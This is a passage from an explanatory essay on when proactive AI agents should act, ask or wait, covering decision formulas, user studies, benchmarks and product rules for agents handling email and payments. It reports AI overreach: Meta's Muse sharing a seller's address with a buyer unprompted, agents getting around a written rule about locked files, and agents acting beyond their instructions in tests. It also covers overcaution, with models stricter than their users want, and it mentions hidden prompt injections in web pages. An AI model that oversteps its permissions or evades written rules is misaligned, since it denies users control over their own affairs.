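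Nielsen's remedy is to show people what they can ask for. He suggests combining typed prompts with buttons and menus, and *Prompt Augmentation* (Nielsen, 2025) describes six ways to help people write prompts, including style galleries, prompt builders and tools that rewrite a prompt. The user still decides to start the task. If the illustrator presses a button marked "chase late payments", she has made an explicit request without writing anything. The articulation barrier is therefore a stronger reason to stop requiring well-written sentences than to let agents start without a request. Ready-made options may, however, change what she asks for, as autocomplete can.

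An agent can also help by asking questions. In *Training Proactive and Personalized LLM Agents* (2025), 33 people with programming experience worked with coding agents that could ask for clarification. More questions could improve the interaction but also make it feel like more work.

### When every word is slow

Making a request takes longest for people who can't speak and who type slowly. Many use augmentative and alternative communication (AAC) devices, which display or speak the words a user types or selects. AAC users typically produce 12 to 18 words a minute, compared with 125 to 185 in speech, according to *I, Robot?* (Weinberg, Gonzalez Penuela and colleagues, 2025). *It's Complicated* (2026) notes that the rate can be as low as two words a minute for people who can't use an ordinary keyboard. At that speed, "send the magazine a friendly reminder about the invoice" takes four and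 a half minutes to enter, while saying it aloud takes about four seconds.

In *The less I type, the better*, Valencia, Cave and colleagues (2023) had 12 AAC users try a language model that wrote phrases to extend short replies, answer questions about their lives and request assistance. When asked "Hey, how is it going?", a user could type "OK" and choose from four longer answers, such as "I'm doing well, thanks". The participants thought the phrases could save them time and physical and mental effort, and they found the help with requests especially useful. But they wanted the phrases to reflect their own style and preferences. Someone having a bad day may not want to say "I'm doing well, thanks", which is more cheerful than "OK".

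A model trained on a user's own words can still misrepresent that user. Tobias Weinberg, who has used AAC full-time for over a decade, recorded his messages for seven months, trained a model on them and used its suggestions every day for three months. The model picked up his multicultural way of talking. But he had avoided swearing and certain jokes while he knew he was being recorded, and he later removed other expressions he didn't want a model to produce on its own, so it learned a politer version of him. It also sometimes suggested intimate details about his life in the wrong company. This is one person's experience, and he can use a full keyboard, so people who type much more slowly may weigh these drawbacks differently.

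Such users have much more to gain from suggestions, but they find it harder to reject a poor one. The illustrator can replace a bad suggestion in a few seconds. Someone who writes two words a minute may accept a suggestion quite a bit worse than her own wording, because typing her own would take several minutes. Weinberg and colleagues cite earlier findings that some AAC users will give up some authorship for speed when time is short, while others worry about authenticity. One user quoted in UMD College of Information's *The AI That Tells a Joke With You* said the AI "matched my intentions and also influenced it".

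A rule that every request must be typed in full would most burden people like the participants in Valencia and colleagues' study. They used the model for three things, including asking for help. The model made asking easier, but the participants still chose whether to ask and which phrase to send.

### Learning what a request leaves out

Someone who finds it easy to ask can still ask for the wrong thing. Suppose the illustrator tells her agent to "chase everyone who owes me money". One of the four debtors is a sick friend, and she has decided not to press him. She didn't mention this because it seemed obvious. An agent that follows the instruction literally will email all four.

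Assistance games are a mathematical model of a machine that treats an instruction as evidence of what someone wants, and doesn't assume it is complete. Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Stuart Russell and colleagues introduced them in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016). A person and a machine act in the same world and receive the same reward:

R(s, a_H, a_R; θ)

Here, s is the state of the world, a_H and a_R are the person's and the machine's actions, and θ represents what the person wants. Only the person knows θ. The machine starts with a probability for each possible θ and revises these probabilities as it observes the person. Because they share the reward, both have a reason to help the machine learn θ. The illustrator's instruction is evidence about θ, but so is her opening her friend's invoice three times without ever sending a reminder.

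Such a machine may defer to the person even if nobody has told it to. Suppose that a reminder to the friend is worth 10 points to the illustrator if she wants it sent and −20 if she doesn't. The agent thinks there is an 80% chance that she wants it sent, and interrupting her with a question costs 1 point. If she always answers correctly, the agent's options are worth:

send it: 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 20 = 4

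do nothing: 0

ask first: 0.8 × 10 − 1 = 7

The agent should ask, even though it thinks the user will probably say yes. Asking interrupts her briefly but lets the agent avoid a serious mistake.

Now suppose the agent is 99% sure. It values sending the reminder at 9.7 points and asking at 8.9, so it sends the reminder. If 99% is the right probability, this is the better choice. But if the evidence justified only 80%, the agent's overconfidence leaves her an average of 3 points worse off, and the agent can't detect the error from its calculation.

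The agent could also be uncertain about the wrong things. Kaur and colleagues point out that uncertainty estimates stop being a safeguard when the agent's understanding of the task omits something important. If the agent considers only whether the illustrator wants the money now or next month, it can weigh those two possibilities perfectly and still never consider that she would rather let her friend keep it.

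The calculation also depends on how reliable the agent thinks her answers are. If it believes that she is busy and refuses 40% of the reminders she would actually want, asking is worth only 0.8 × 0.6 × 10 − 1 = 3.8 points, and the agent will send the reminder without asking. An agent that trusts its user's judgement too little therefore has a reason to stop consulting her.

Behaviour is also easy to misread. In some versions of the theory, the person chooses actions partly to teach the machine, and the machine interprets them as lessons. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) mentions the criticism that this may work badly if the person isn't trying to teach. The illustrator might delete a draft reminder while tidying a folder, and an agent that treats this as a lesson would conclude that she dislikes reminders.

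The problem gets harder when an agent works for several people. *Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues, 2020) shows that people who want different things may have a reason to mislead the agent about their preferences. If the illustrator shared her agent with a business partner, each might exaggerate how much they cared about a decision to get their way.

Assistance games are a good argument for interpreting requests in light of everything the agent knows, but a weaker one for acting without a request. In the basic model, a request is one more piece of evidence, and a sufficiently confident agent can act without it. With a permission ledger like Tang and colleagues', the illustrator's agent could use its beliefs to leave her friend off the list, but not to add a client she hadn't asked it to chase.

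### What proactive help does for programmers

Much of the experimental evidence on the benefits of unrequested help comes from programming, where an assistant can see the work and researchers can test the result. In *Need Help?* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2024), 65 students wrote code for 20 minutes with an ordinary chat assistant and 20 minutes with one that also offered suggestions unasked. Their code passed about 12% to 18% more of the test cases with the proactive assistant, depending on which version of it they used.

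Some of the benefit came from suggestions the students wouldn't have requested. One student said the assistant had suggested things they "didn't consider and didn't know to ask for". In the tasks that involved building a larger system, students were told to write tests, but only 13.3% of the programs written with the ordinary assistant included any, compared with 33.3% of those written with the proactive ones.

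But the comparison wasn't quite fair, because only the proactive assistant could see the student's code. One student called it better because it "had more context". The study didn't include an assistant that could see the code but waited to be asked, and such an assistant might have achieved much of the same gain.

Small changes in timing made a large difference to whether people liked the help. One version waited 20 seconds between suggestions and offered up to three at a time, and 90% of its users preferred it to the ordinary assistant. Another waited five seconds and offered up to five. Its users still passed more tests than with the ordinary assistant, but only 47% preferred it, and some called it "distracting" and "annoying".

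Pu, Lazaro and colleagues (2025), in *Assistance or Disruption?*, found a smaller gain from proactive help. Eighteen programmers each used three versions of an assistant. They took an average of 34.5 seconds to interpret each response and work it into their code with the version that waited for prompts, and about 19 or 20 seconds with the two proactive versions. But the proactive versions didn't significantly reduce the time they spent finishing the tasks or telling the assistant what they wanted, even though several complained about the effort of prompting.

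Users also felt much more disrupted by the proactive versions than by the one that waited to be asked. On a scale from 1 to 7, they rated disruption at 1.56 for the version that waited, 4.61 for a proactive version that gave little sign of what it was doing, and 3.78 for one that showed where it was working. Both proactive versions could edit the code as well as send messages. Of 398 unrequested interventions, users engaged with 53.3%, ignored or missed 34.7% and found 12.1% disruptive. One participant said, "the more proactivity there was, the less ownership I felt".

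*Developer Interaction Patterns with Proactive AI* (Kuo, Sergeyuk and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar experience among 15 professional developers who completed a five-day study at work, using an assistant that offered to improve the quality of their code. They took 45.4 seconds to respond to a suggestion when the assistant had started the conversation and 101.4 seconds when they had. They may have found the unrequested suggestions easier to understand, asked for help mainly with harder problems, or checked the unrequested suggestions less carefully. Only 27% of them rated the suggestions as reliable, so faster responses aren't obviously a good thing.

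How much developers welcomed help depended on what they had just done. They engaged with 52% of the offers made after they had committed their code, or saved a finished piece of work to the project's history. They dismissed 62% of the offers of more help made after they had rejected one of the assistant's edits, and one developer said such an offer felt "like advertisement". Pu and colleagues' participants also welcomed help after they had run a program, but not when they had only stopped typing, because they were often thinking. In both studies, people responded best to offers that followed a deliberate action of their own. Committing code shows that the developer has finished something and may be ready for a review, even though they haven't asked for one.

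Outside programming, an agent that spoke first may have done harm. In *When May I Help You?*, Vitry, Maeder and colleagues (2026) put 28 pairs of people in an escape room with a small humanoid robot. For half the pairs, the robot spoke only when someone said its name, apart from passing on scheduled hints. For the others, it responded to everything they said and spoke up after 90 seconds without interaction. Thirteen of the 14 pairs with the quieter robot solved the room, compared with 10 of the 14 with the talkative one. In such a small study, a difference that size could easily be due to chance. But the pairs with the talkative robot were no more successful, despite having over three times as many exchanges with it.

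## When should an agent ask before acting?

An agent that notices the illustrator's late invoice can send a reminder, ask her about it, or keep quiet until she brings it up. In *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (1999), Horvitz gave a rule for choosing between these options as he looked for a middle way between the two sides of the Shneiderman–Maes debate. His test case was LookOut, an add-on for Microsoft Outlook. Each time users opened a message, LookOut estimated the probability that they would want to see their calendar or schedule an appointment. It did nothing if the probability was low, asked the user if it was moderate, and filled in an appointment for the user to check and save if it was high.

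Horvitz begins with two options, acting and doing nothing. Let p be the probability that the user wants the action, b what she gains from an action she wants, and c what she loses from one she doesn't. If doing nothing is worth 0, then

value of acting = pb − (1 − p)c

and acting is better than doing nothing when

p > c / (b + c)

(Horvitz gives each of the four outcomes its own utility, but the threshold is the same.) Suppose the illustrator gains 2 points from a reminder she wants and loses 2 from one she doesn't. The agent should send the reminder if p is above 0.5. If she would lose 200 points from an unwanted action, p has to be above 0.99.

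The threshold for acting depends on the circumstances. An unwanted action does more harm when the user is concentrating on something else, so the agent should be surer before acting. When the user is in a hurry, missing out on help does more harm, so the agent can act when it is less sure. Screen size also matters in Horvitz's account, because an unwanted calendar window does less harm when it doesn't cover what the user is reading.

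Asking is a third option. It takes up some of the user's time and attention, which we can call k. If she always answers correctly, she gets the action when she wants it and avoids it when she doesn't, so

value of asking = pb − k

Asking is better than waiting when p is above k/b, and better than acting when p is below 1 − k/c. The agent therefore asks only when p is between these two thresholds. LookOut's users could set both thresholds themselves, or enter how much they valued each outcome and let the program calculate the thresholds.

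### When the user approves the wrong thing

Horvitz uses a single number for what happens when a system asks about something the user doesn't want, and notes that this is typically better than doing it. How much better depends on whether she refuses. Let e be the probability that she approves an action she doesn't want, and assume for simplicity that she always approves the ones she does. Then

value of asking = pb − (1 − p)ec − k

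The table shows what difference this makes by giving the values of p for which each option is best. It uses invented values of b = 2 and k = 0.5, and two invented losses. The illustrator loses 2 points if the agent sends an unwanted reminder, and 200 if it hands her best client's invoice to a debt collector when she doesn't want that. For e, the table compares a user who approves no unwanted actions with one who approves 40% of them, roughly the share of overreach that Yan's participants let through.

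| Loss if unwanted | Unwanted actions approved | Wait | Ask | Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | none | below 0.25 | 0.25 to 0.75 | above 0.75 |
| 200 | none | below 0.25 | 0.25 to 0.9975 | above 0.9975 |
| 2 | 40% | below 0.46 | 0.46 to 0.58 | above 0.58 |
| 200 | 40% | below 0.982 | 0.982 to 0.996 | above 0.996 |

With a reliable user, a bigger possible loss is a reason to ask more. The agent should ask about the debt collector over three-quarters of the range, because asking loses half a point and prevents any chance of losing 200. With a user who approves 40% of unwanted actions, the agent should wait over nearly the whole range. If the agent is 90% sure that the user wants the debt collector, asking is worth 1.3 points with a reliable user and −6.7 with the fallible one. The value is negative because there is a 4% chance that the fallible user doesn't want the debt collector and approves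 it anyway.

A user would presumably check a referral to a debt collector more carefully than a reminder, so 40% is probably too high for the referral. But a much lower e still matters. If the user approves only one in 50 unwanted referrals, the agent should still wait until p reaches 0.75, compared with 0.25 for a user who never makes this mistake. The effect of mistaken approvals depends on e multiplied by c, so rare ones can matter more than frequent ones if the action is harmful enough.

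Once she approves half of the unwanted reminders she is asked about, asking is never the best option, however likely she is to want the reminder. The interruption then bothers her more than the unwanted emails it prevents. The agent should send the reminder if it is fairly sure she wants it, and otherwise do nothing.

In the last column, an agent that is 99.7% sure should hand over the invoice without asking if the user is fallible, but should ask if she is reliable. As in an assistance game, the less an agent can rely on the user's answers, the less reason it has to ask her. Anyone who finds this uncomfortable has a reason to rule out unrequested costly actions before any calculation, as Tang and colleagues do with their permission ledger. The agent then chooses only between asking and waiting, and with the figures above it should wait unless it is at least 98.2% sure.

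An explicit request raises p without the agent having to ask a question. If the illustrator types "send this one to the debt collector", the agent has much better evidence of what she wants than it could get from her accounts. Even so, p has to exceed 0.996 before the agent should proceed without a further check, and agents misread vague requests far more often than four times in a thousand. So for actions where a mistake would do the most harm, the formula can favour requiring both an explicit request and a confirmation prompt.

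Horvitz also suggests doing less when unsure, which avoids much of this. When LookOut couldn't tell which day a message referred to, it showed the user the whole week instead of guessing at an appointment. The illustrator's agent could similarly draft a reminder and leave it in a folder. If an unneeded draft is worth −0.1 points to her and a useful one is worth 1, the agent should write the draft without asking first whenever p is above about 0.09.

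### What the formula gets wrong

All of this assumes that the agent knows p. For high-stakes actions it must know p very precisely, because asking the fallible user is best only when p is between 0.982 and 0.996. Suppose the agent thinks it is 99.7% sure about the debt collector when the evidence supports only 95%. It expects acting to gain the freelancer about 1.4 points, but acting loses her 8.1 on average. She would have trouble noticing this overconfidence, because a 99.7% confidence level implies three errors in a thousand cases, and she will never send that many clients to a debt collector.

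Fu, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *PRISM*, ran into this problem with a close relative of Horvitz's rule. Their agent estimates the probability n that the user needs help and the probability that she would accept an offer. It makes the offer only if the second probability is at least

c / (c + nm)

where c is the cost of an unwanted offer and m is the cost of missing a chance to help. If the two costs are equal, the agent wants a 50% chance of acceptance when the need is certain, and an 80% chance when the need is only 25% likely.

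They tested this on events from ProactiveBench, Lu and colleagues' benchmark, using a small model with no special training in estimating these probabilities. A plain threshold of 0.5 had an F1 score (which combines precision and recall) of 80.7%, compared with 70.3% for the formula above and 46.8% for a version that used the costs but ignored n. F1 ignores costs, so a deliberately cautious threshold will score lower on it. But the costs-only version also reduced precision from 72% to 60%, even though it made fewer offers. A stricter threshold should raise precision, so the model's probabilities can't have been much of a guide to which offers were wanted.

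Training the model to estimate the probabilities raised F1 to 86.6% with the formula in use. Both probabilities were necessary. When the trained agent considered only whether the user would accept, fewer than half of its offers were judged wanted, compared with 77% when it also considered need. Language models did most of the judging, though they agreed with human volunteers on 89% of a sample.

An agent that learns p by taking approvals at face value can overestimate it. Suppose the illustrator never wants a certain kind of reminder but approves it 40% of the time because the prompt arrives while she is drawing. The agent concludes that p is 0.4 and values asking at 0.4 × 2 − 0.5 = 0.3 points, when the true value is −1.3. Unless she complains, it will keep asking and will send 40% of these unwanted reminders with her approval on record.

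LookOut avoided that mistake by learning from what users did for themselves. If someone opened the calendar soon after reading a message, LookOut labeled the message as relevant to scheduling. But like ProAgentBench, it missed needs that users had forgotten or never noticed. If someone forgot to schedule a meeting, LookOut labeled the message as irrelevant, so p appeared low even though the user needed help.

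Such needs can also have a very large b. Suppose that registering for sales tax on time would save the illustrator 200 points, and that registering by mistake would lose her 20. Even if she approves 40% of unwanted registrations, the agent should raise the subject whenever p is between about 0.04 and 0.96. Under the same formula, then, the agent should stay quiet about debt collectors but mention a deadline she has never heard of, as long as its estimate of p isn't close to zero.

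When the user knows about a need, waiting is worth more than 0, because she may well ask by herself and the agent may have better evidence tomorrow. Tang and colleagues give silence its own value for this reason. If she would ask for half of the reminders she wants, waiting is worth half of pb, ignoring the delay and the effort of typing. With a reliable user, asking about a reminder then becomes worthwhile at p = 0.5 instead of 0.25. With a user who approves 40% of unwanted reminders, asking is never the best choice, and the agent should wait when p is below about 0.67 and act when it is above.

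### What a question costs

Designers also tend to guess the value of k. *Agentic Coding Needs Proactivity, Not Just Autonomy* (2026) cites research in which developers took 10 to 15 minutes to recover from an on-screen interruption while fixing a bug, and 30 to 60 minutes during work on architecture or security. A question that takes five seconds to answer can therefore use up much more of a developer's time. If the lost time outweighs the most the user could gain from the action, the agent shouldn't ask, whatever the value of p.

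The agent could ask later, though. Horvitz's group found that people spent more time reading longer messages before opening their calendars, so LookOut delayed its offers accordingly. Kuo and colleagues similarly found that developers were more willing to respond just after committing their code. Another hour makes no difference to a reminder already three weeks late, so the agent might as well wait until the illustrator stops drawing.

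Having to ask interrupts the user too. *Agentic Coding Needs Proactivity* also cites a study of 17 developers and 4,910 tasks, which found that self-interruptions could be more disruptive than external ones. The formula leaves out this kind of disruption, which occurs if the illustrator remembers the invoice and stops drawing to type a request before she forgets again.

In *Ask Less, Ask Better*, Zhang, Rezaeian and colleagues (2026) make the most detailed attempt to measure how much of a user's attention questions take. They tested eight models on customer-service tasks in which simulated users had preferences they revealed only when asked. Each question counted as one unit of attention, plus up to one unit for being hard to read and up to one for being avoidable, for example because the user had already given the answer. A language model assigned the scores. To check them, two people compared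 pairs of conversations with the same number of questions. When they found one conversation more tiring than the other, it was the one with the higher attention score 75% of the time.

Pointless questions seem to have bothered the annotators more than long ones. The score for whether a question was worth asking agreed with their judgements almost as well as the full cost measure did, while the number of words in the questions was barely better than chance. The number of questions wasn't a very good guide either. When one conversation had more questions than the other, the annotators found it more tiring overall only 62.5% of the time.

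Without a limit, the agents asked an average of 2.84 questions per task. Limits of one, two and three questions reduced the burden on users' attention by 73%, 52% and 36%. The agents kept 86% to 94% of their task reward, but they could earn much of that reward without asking. Of the extra reward that came from asking, they kept only 49%, 71% and 80%. Zhang and colleagues calculate that a limit of three is worthwhile for users who would give up about two points of reward, on a 100-point scale, to avoid one unit of that burden.

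They also tested an agent that did something close to Horvitz's calculation. It compared the information it expected from each question with a threshold for the burden of asking. This method didn't reduce the demand on users' attention, while telling agents to ask sparingly reduced it by 16%. Only a hard limit made a large difference, which suggests that the models were poor at estimating the value of their questions.

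Some models were much better at asking questions than others. In the telephone-company tasks, GPT-6 Astra asked 1.6 questions on average and gained 31.9 points of reward from them, while the much older GPT-4.1 asked 5.7 and gained 5.5. The most efficient models did best with a limit of two or three questions, and most of the others with a limit of one. But asking too few questions can be the bigger problem. In the shopping tasks, agents with no limit still found out only 31% of what the users wanted.

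These questions were mostly about details of tasks the simulated users had already requested. The simulated users never got tired or clicked "yes" just to dismiss a question. The results are therefore better evidence about k than about e.

Horvitz's rule also treats each decision separately, but a task may have dozens of steps. If each of ten steps has a 95% chance of going right, all ten go right only about 60% of the time, and a mistake in the second step can spoil the eight that follow. Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025), in *When Should Users Check?*, extended the calculation to find where in a task an agent should stop to minimize the expected total time, including the time to find mistakes and redo the work. Forty-eight people supervised agents that stopped at these points and agents that asked for confirmation only at the end. The intermediate checks reduced their completion time by 13.5%,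 and 39 of the 48 preferred them.

More checks would not necessarily be better. One of the eight participants in an earlier part of the study said that if every step needed checking, "I'd rather do it myself". Zhou and colleagues also measure everything in time, which suits mistakes that a user can repair by redoing the work, but not mistakes like sending a client the wrong email.

In *When Should the Agent Speak?*, a 2026 survey of always-on assistants, Tao An organises the field around the principle that an agent should intervene if the expected benefit of acting exceeds the expected burden of interrupting. Researchers who studied interruptions between 1999 and 2017 estimated that burden carefully but lacked capable agents. Those building proactive agents since 2024 have capable agents, but each paper addresses only part of the burden, such as false alarms, mental effort or computing time.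 The two groups rarely cite each other.

Tao An thinks measurement is the main obstacle. Health apps can already run the kind of randomised comparison that Tang and colleagues propose because they have a validated outcome to improve, whereas general assistants do not.

### Do models apply a rule like this?

Companies usually let a language model decide whether to ask, without giving it values of b, c and k. We can test whether its decisions respond to the things that should matter. *DelegationBench* (Pochampally, 2026) contains 156 short scenarios, each with an instruction, some context and a proposed action. Ten models judged every scenario five times, choosing each time to act, ask for permission, ask for a missing fact, or refuse.

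Ninety-six of the scenarios form 48 pairs, and the two scenarios in each pair are meant to differ in one respect. In one pair, the agent proposes moving a meeting to 3 p.m., and the user has either asked for exactly that or asked the agent to review tomorrow's calendar for conflicts and report back. Other pairs vary the stakes, whether the user can undo the action (for example, moving a picture to the Trash versus deleting it permanently), and whether other people will see the result.

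Whether the user had asked for the action mattered most. When the instruction no longer covered the action, the models chose to act 78 to 100 percentage points less often. Making the action irreversible lowered the rate by 17 to 63 points, and raising the stakes lowered it by 0 to 65. Visibility made little difference. Horvitz's rule predicts the direction of the first three effects, since a missing request lowers p, and irreversibility and higher stakes raise c. But the effects of irreversibility and stakes varied widely between models. Thirteen of the 24 pairs testing these two factors also changed something else by accident, so both ranges are rough.

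People were much less strict about requiring a request. Three computer science students labelled the same 12 pairs of scenarios, and their votes to act fell only from 29 of 36 (80.6%) to 19 of 36 (52.8%) when the user hadn't asked for the action. In eight of the 12 unrequested cases, including the meeting case, a majority still said the agent should go ahead. This is some evidence that an agent that always waits to be asked would be stricter than its users want.

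This isn't strong evidence. Only three students voted, and on balance one switched in one of 12 cases and another in seven, so three others could easily have produced a different average. The students were also voting on someone else's calendar. The models may have been unusually strict because they were prompted to judge whether the user's instruction sufficiently authorised the action, which invites a narrow reading. The wording certainly affected their choices. Across five equivalent versions of the question, the share of cases in which a model chose to act varied by 4 to 52.5 percentage points, depending on the model.

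Agreeing often with the students didn't show that a model was weighing the right things either. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite agreed with them most often, yet raising the stakes didn't change how often it chose to act in any of the 12 pairs. Pochampally also wrote a crude rule based on risky words and on phrases suggesting that a fact was missing. The rule agreed with the students more often than eight of the ten models, although its answer changed in only nine of the 48 pairs.

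The models then got 48 of the scenarios as tasks to carry out with simulated tools, without seeing a proposed action. All ten asked the user less often than they had chosen to when judging proposed actions. The rate fell from 47.5% to 4.2% for Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, but only from 19.2% to 15.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol. An agent that would choose to ask when shown a proposal to move a meeting may move it without asking when it has access to the calendar. That could help explain why models that are strict about scope when judging proposals still overreach in benchmarks of real tasks.

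However, models that asked less did not always act more. In the 29 scenarios where Pochampally could compare models' judgments with their actions, Flash-Lite judged that it should act 45.5% of the time but used the tool 81.4% of the time. By contrast, five of the ten models used the tool less often than they had judged they should. An agent told only to review a calendar may never consider moving anything, so it has nothing to ask about. The two tests also differed in format, and only one mentioned permission, so it is unclear why these five models used the tool less.

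Models did far better when someone wrote the rule down. Pochampally gave three models, including Flash-Lite, policies such as one that let the agent reschedule a meeting if all invitees were employees, unless the meeting was in a protected time slot. Their accuracy, averaged over cases that called for acting and cases that called for asking, was 97.3% to 100%, and all six mistakes were unnecessary questions. In a separate test with standing policies, models from five families acted without the required approval in only 2 of 600 cases. When the simulated user refused permission, none went ahead in 268 attempts.

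Those tests spelled out every relevant fact, which made the rules easier to apply than they would be in the middle of a long job. One of the agents Lim and Neo tested still tried to get around a written rule about locked files. But with a standing rule, the agent doesn't have to estimate p and c for every email. The illustrator could write "never involve a debt collector unless I bring it up" once, in advance, and the agent would only have to work out whether she had brought it up.

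## What do current products and laws require the user to decide?

The illustrator would have to write her rule about debt collectors herself, but the companies that sell proactive agents have already set some limits for her. Xcelcor's *ChatGPT dots can now sign in to websites for you* (2026), which draws on OpenAI's help pages as of December 3, reports that the user must take over from a dot for the most sensitive actions, such as changing a password or transferring money. OpenAI designed dots to ask before making a payment or a booking.

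### What a dot may do alone

A dot needs no approval for background research, which uses read-only tools. Keverenge reports that users can write Custom Rules that require approval for other actions or block them. OpenAI also lists "a separate check before dots act" among its safeguards. An action may therefore have to pass a rule the user wrote, OpenAI's check and a prompt on the user's screen.

Since December 2, a dot can also sign in to websites with a saved login once the user approves. Xcelcor notes that the dot then stays signed in until the session expires or the user clears the site's cookies. One approval can therefore cover later visits, much like a standing rule. If the illustrator lets her dot into her accounting website on Monday, it may still be able to read her invoices there on Thursday. She can separately choose "Always ask", which makes the dot ask before it opens each new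 site. OpenAI doesn't recommend the "Always allow" setting.

Hidden instructions in a web page or email can trick the dot into doing something the user didn't ask for. OpenAI says its defences reduce this risk but "do not eliminate it". Leaving transfers to the user prevents an attacker from using the dot to move money, as long as something other than the model's own judgement enforces the limit.

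Users have less control over what a dot has inferred about them. They can change a Custom Rule, but they "currently cannot view, delete, or directly modify individual dot memories". If a dot has wrongly inferred that the illustrator likes stern reminders, she can't look up that inference and correct it. If she realises the mistake, she can still write a rule that overrides it.

OpenAI's limits on what its agents can do with money have changed little since it released ChatGPT agent in July 2025. It trained that agent to refuse bank transfers and to ask before making a purchase, and it required users to actively supervise the agent while it sent email. In OpenAI's launch example for dots, a tester who had forgotten an invoice only had to approve it before the dot sent it.

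### Buying and selling

OpenAI launched ChatGPT Wallet on November 13, 2026, for Pro subscribers in the United States, and promises a security check for every purchase (*Introducing ChatGPT Wallet*, 2026). The user adds a card once. Before each purchase, she reviews the items, the total and the card, then approves with a check such as Face ID or a fingerprint (Constantin, *OpenAI wants ChatGPT Wallet to be ‘safe and easy to use’*, 2026). The card network issues a token in place of the card number, so neither the shop nor the agent sees the real one. The approval leaves a record of what she allowed the agent to buy, and a fingerprint is good evidence of who approved the order, though not of whether she read it.

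OpenAI doesn't intend to keep asking users to approve every purchase. It expects them to pre-approve purchases by setting standing rules for "spending limits, purchase categories, or time periods" (Steele, 2026, *OpenAI rolls out ChatGPT Wallet to let Dots AI agents make purchases*). Yan's participants struggled with broad categories like these. A limit of €50 a week on art supplies would keep the illustrator's losses small, but her agent could still spend the €50 on paper she doesn't need.

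Meta's Muse, launched on September 8, has a similar rule for purchases. When Muse reached the UK in November, Meta said that users must approve each purchase separately, even if they have already connected the shop and saved a payment method, according to GeekRadar's *Meta launches Muse in the UK* (2026). One payment route uses a virtual card that works only for the approved purchase, which should stop the agent from spending the money on something else. But a card limit can't prevent the agent from buying the wrong shoe size at the right price, as GeekRadar points out, so the user has to notice the mistake.

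Muse has separate permissions for reading and sending email. It also keeps a log, and the user can watch its browser, take over, or stop the task.

A rule about purchases doesn't cover everything a user might regret. *This Meta Muse incident is a scary warning about trusting AI agents* (Sood, 2026) describes how Muse handled a Facebook Marketplace listing for a user called Matt Robb. Muse negotiated with a buyer, agreed a price, shared Robb's address and arranged a pickup without Robb realising that someone was coming to his home. Meta was investigating, and it was unclear whether Muse had exceeded its permissions or used ones Robb had already given it.

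Robb was selling, so he never reached a checkout, where Muse would have had to stop. Someone could reasonably read his request for help with the listing as covering a negotiation. But giving a stranger his address can't be undone, and Muse arguably had more reason to ask him before doing that than before making many small purchases.

Some businesses don't let agents act for their customers. Constantin reports that Amazon blocks agents from buying on its site, that United Airlines announced in November that it would stop them from booking tickets, and that the financial companies Schwab and JPMorgan also block them. These companies' customers have to do these things themselves, whatever they have told their agents.

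### Who approves Duet's actions?

Anthropic's Claude Duet comes closest to the illustrator's agent. *Anthropic joins Meta and OpenAI’s personal AI assistant race with Duet* (Shao, 2026) reports that Duet can search a user's accounts unprompted, find unpaid invoices and write the reminders. It checks the accounts every few hours, partly because constant checking would use up the subscriber's quota.

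Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Duet* (October 21, 2026) promises that Duet "checks with you before it acts on your behalf". It also states that the auto mode classifier, the automatic checker used in Claude Code, approves Duet's actions, and that Anthropic built Duet to decide for itself "when to check with you first". These statements are compatible if the classifier reviews everything and Duet asks the user only about actions that affect other people. In that case, the promise depends on what counts as acting on the user's behalf, which the model at least partly decides. In Yang and colleagues' test with ambiguous requests, Claude Code's checker let through about half of the overreach.

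Duet's rule on credentials depends less on judgement. Anthropic designed the system so that Duet never directly sees passwords or sign-in tokens and therefore can't leak them.

### What developers tell their models

When no product rule applies, the limits on what the model does have to come from its training. In September 2025, OpenAI added a principle to its Model Spec, the public document describing how it intends its models to behave, that a model should act within a scope of autonomy agreed with the people it works for. The scope covers which smaller goals the model may pursue, which side effects are acceptable and when it must stop for approval. Side effects include spending money, disclosing data and changing files. The model should prefer methods whose side effects are few and easy to reverse. If it can't tell whether the user would accept a side effect, it should ask, or stop and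 explain why.

In the constitution it published for Claude in January 2026, Anthropic tells Claude to interpret requests "neither too literally nor too liberally", and gives an example of each mistake. Someone who asks for a word that means "happy" may want several to choose from, so offering only one may be too literal. Someone who asks for help with the flow of an essay probably doesn't want its argument changed, so rewriting the content would be too liberal. By the same standard, an agent asked for a friendly reminder about an invoice should probably attach it, but shouldn't add a late fee.

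The constitution also asks Claude not to take high-stakes actions on its own that the people it works for "would prohibit if asked". Claude has to guess at unstated wishes here, but the guess can only reduce what it does. If the illustrator's agent suspects that she would forbid an email to her sick friend, it should not send one, even though her instruction covered everyone who owes her money. The constitution recognises that waiting for a person can greatly delay long tasks. It suggests that Claude keep working where it can while a question is pending, and that a pause is most likely to be worthwhile just before a destructive action.

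Neither document rules out unrequested work. A user who switches on Duet has arguably asked it to look for unpaid invoices, which would put a draft reminder within scope. It is harder to say how much else she has asked for. Both documents describe how models should behave, but models from both companies have overreached in tests.

### Signing an instruction to pay

A shop or a bank can't see the conversation between a user and her agent, so it needs other evidence that she wanted to buy something. Google's Agent Payments Protocol, announced in September 2025, provides this evidence through mandates, which are digitally signed records. The signature lets others check who agreed to a mandate and whether anyone has altered it since. The first version of the protocol has three kinds of mandate, which record what the user wants, what is in the basket and how she will pay.

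Suppose the illustrator wants a drawing tablet for under €300 and stays to complete the purchase. She tells her agent, which records the request as an Intent Mandate and looks for a tablet. A shop offers one for €280 and signs the basket, committing to sell those items at that price. She then sees the basket on a screen that the agent doesn't control and signs it with her device, for example by fingerprint. This creates a Cart Mandate, which ties her approval to this tablet, shop and price. The card network and her bank also receive a Payment Mandate, which shows that an agent was involved and that she was present. The bank can use this to judge the risk of fraud and may ask her to complete another check.

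Now suppose every suitable tablet costs €340, and she wants the agent to buy one if the price falls. She has to sign the Intent Mandate in advance. It can list acceptable shops or products, require that the purchase be refundable, and set an expiry date. Three weeks later, a tablet drops to €280 while she is asleep. The agent obtains the shop's signed basket, checks it against her conditions and buys the tablet without a second signature. The Payment Mandate records that she was absent. If the shop isn't sure that the tablet matches her instructions, it can require her to come back and confirm.

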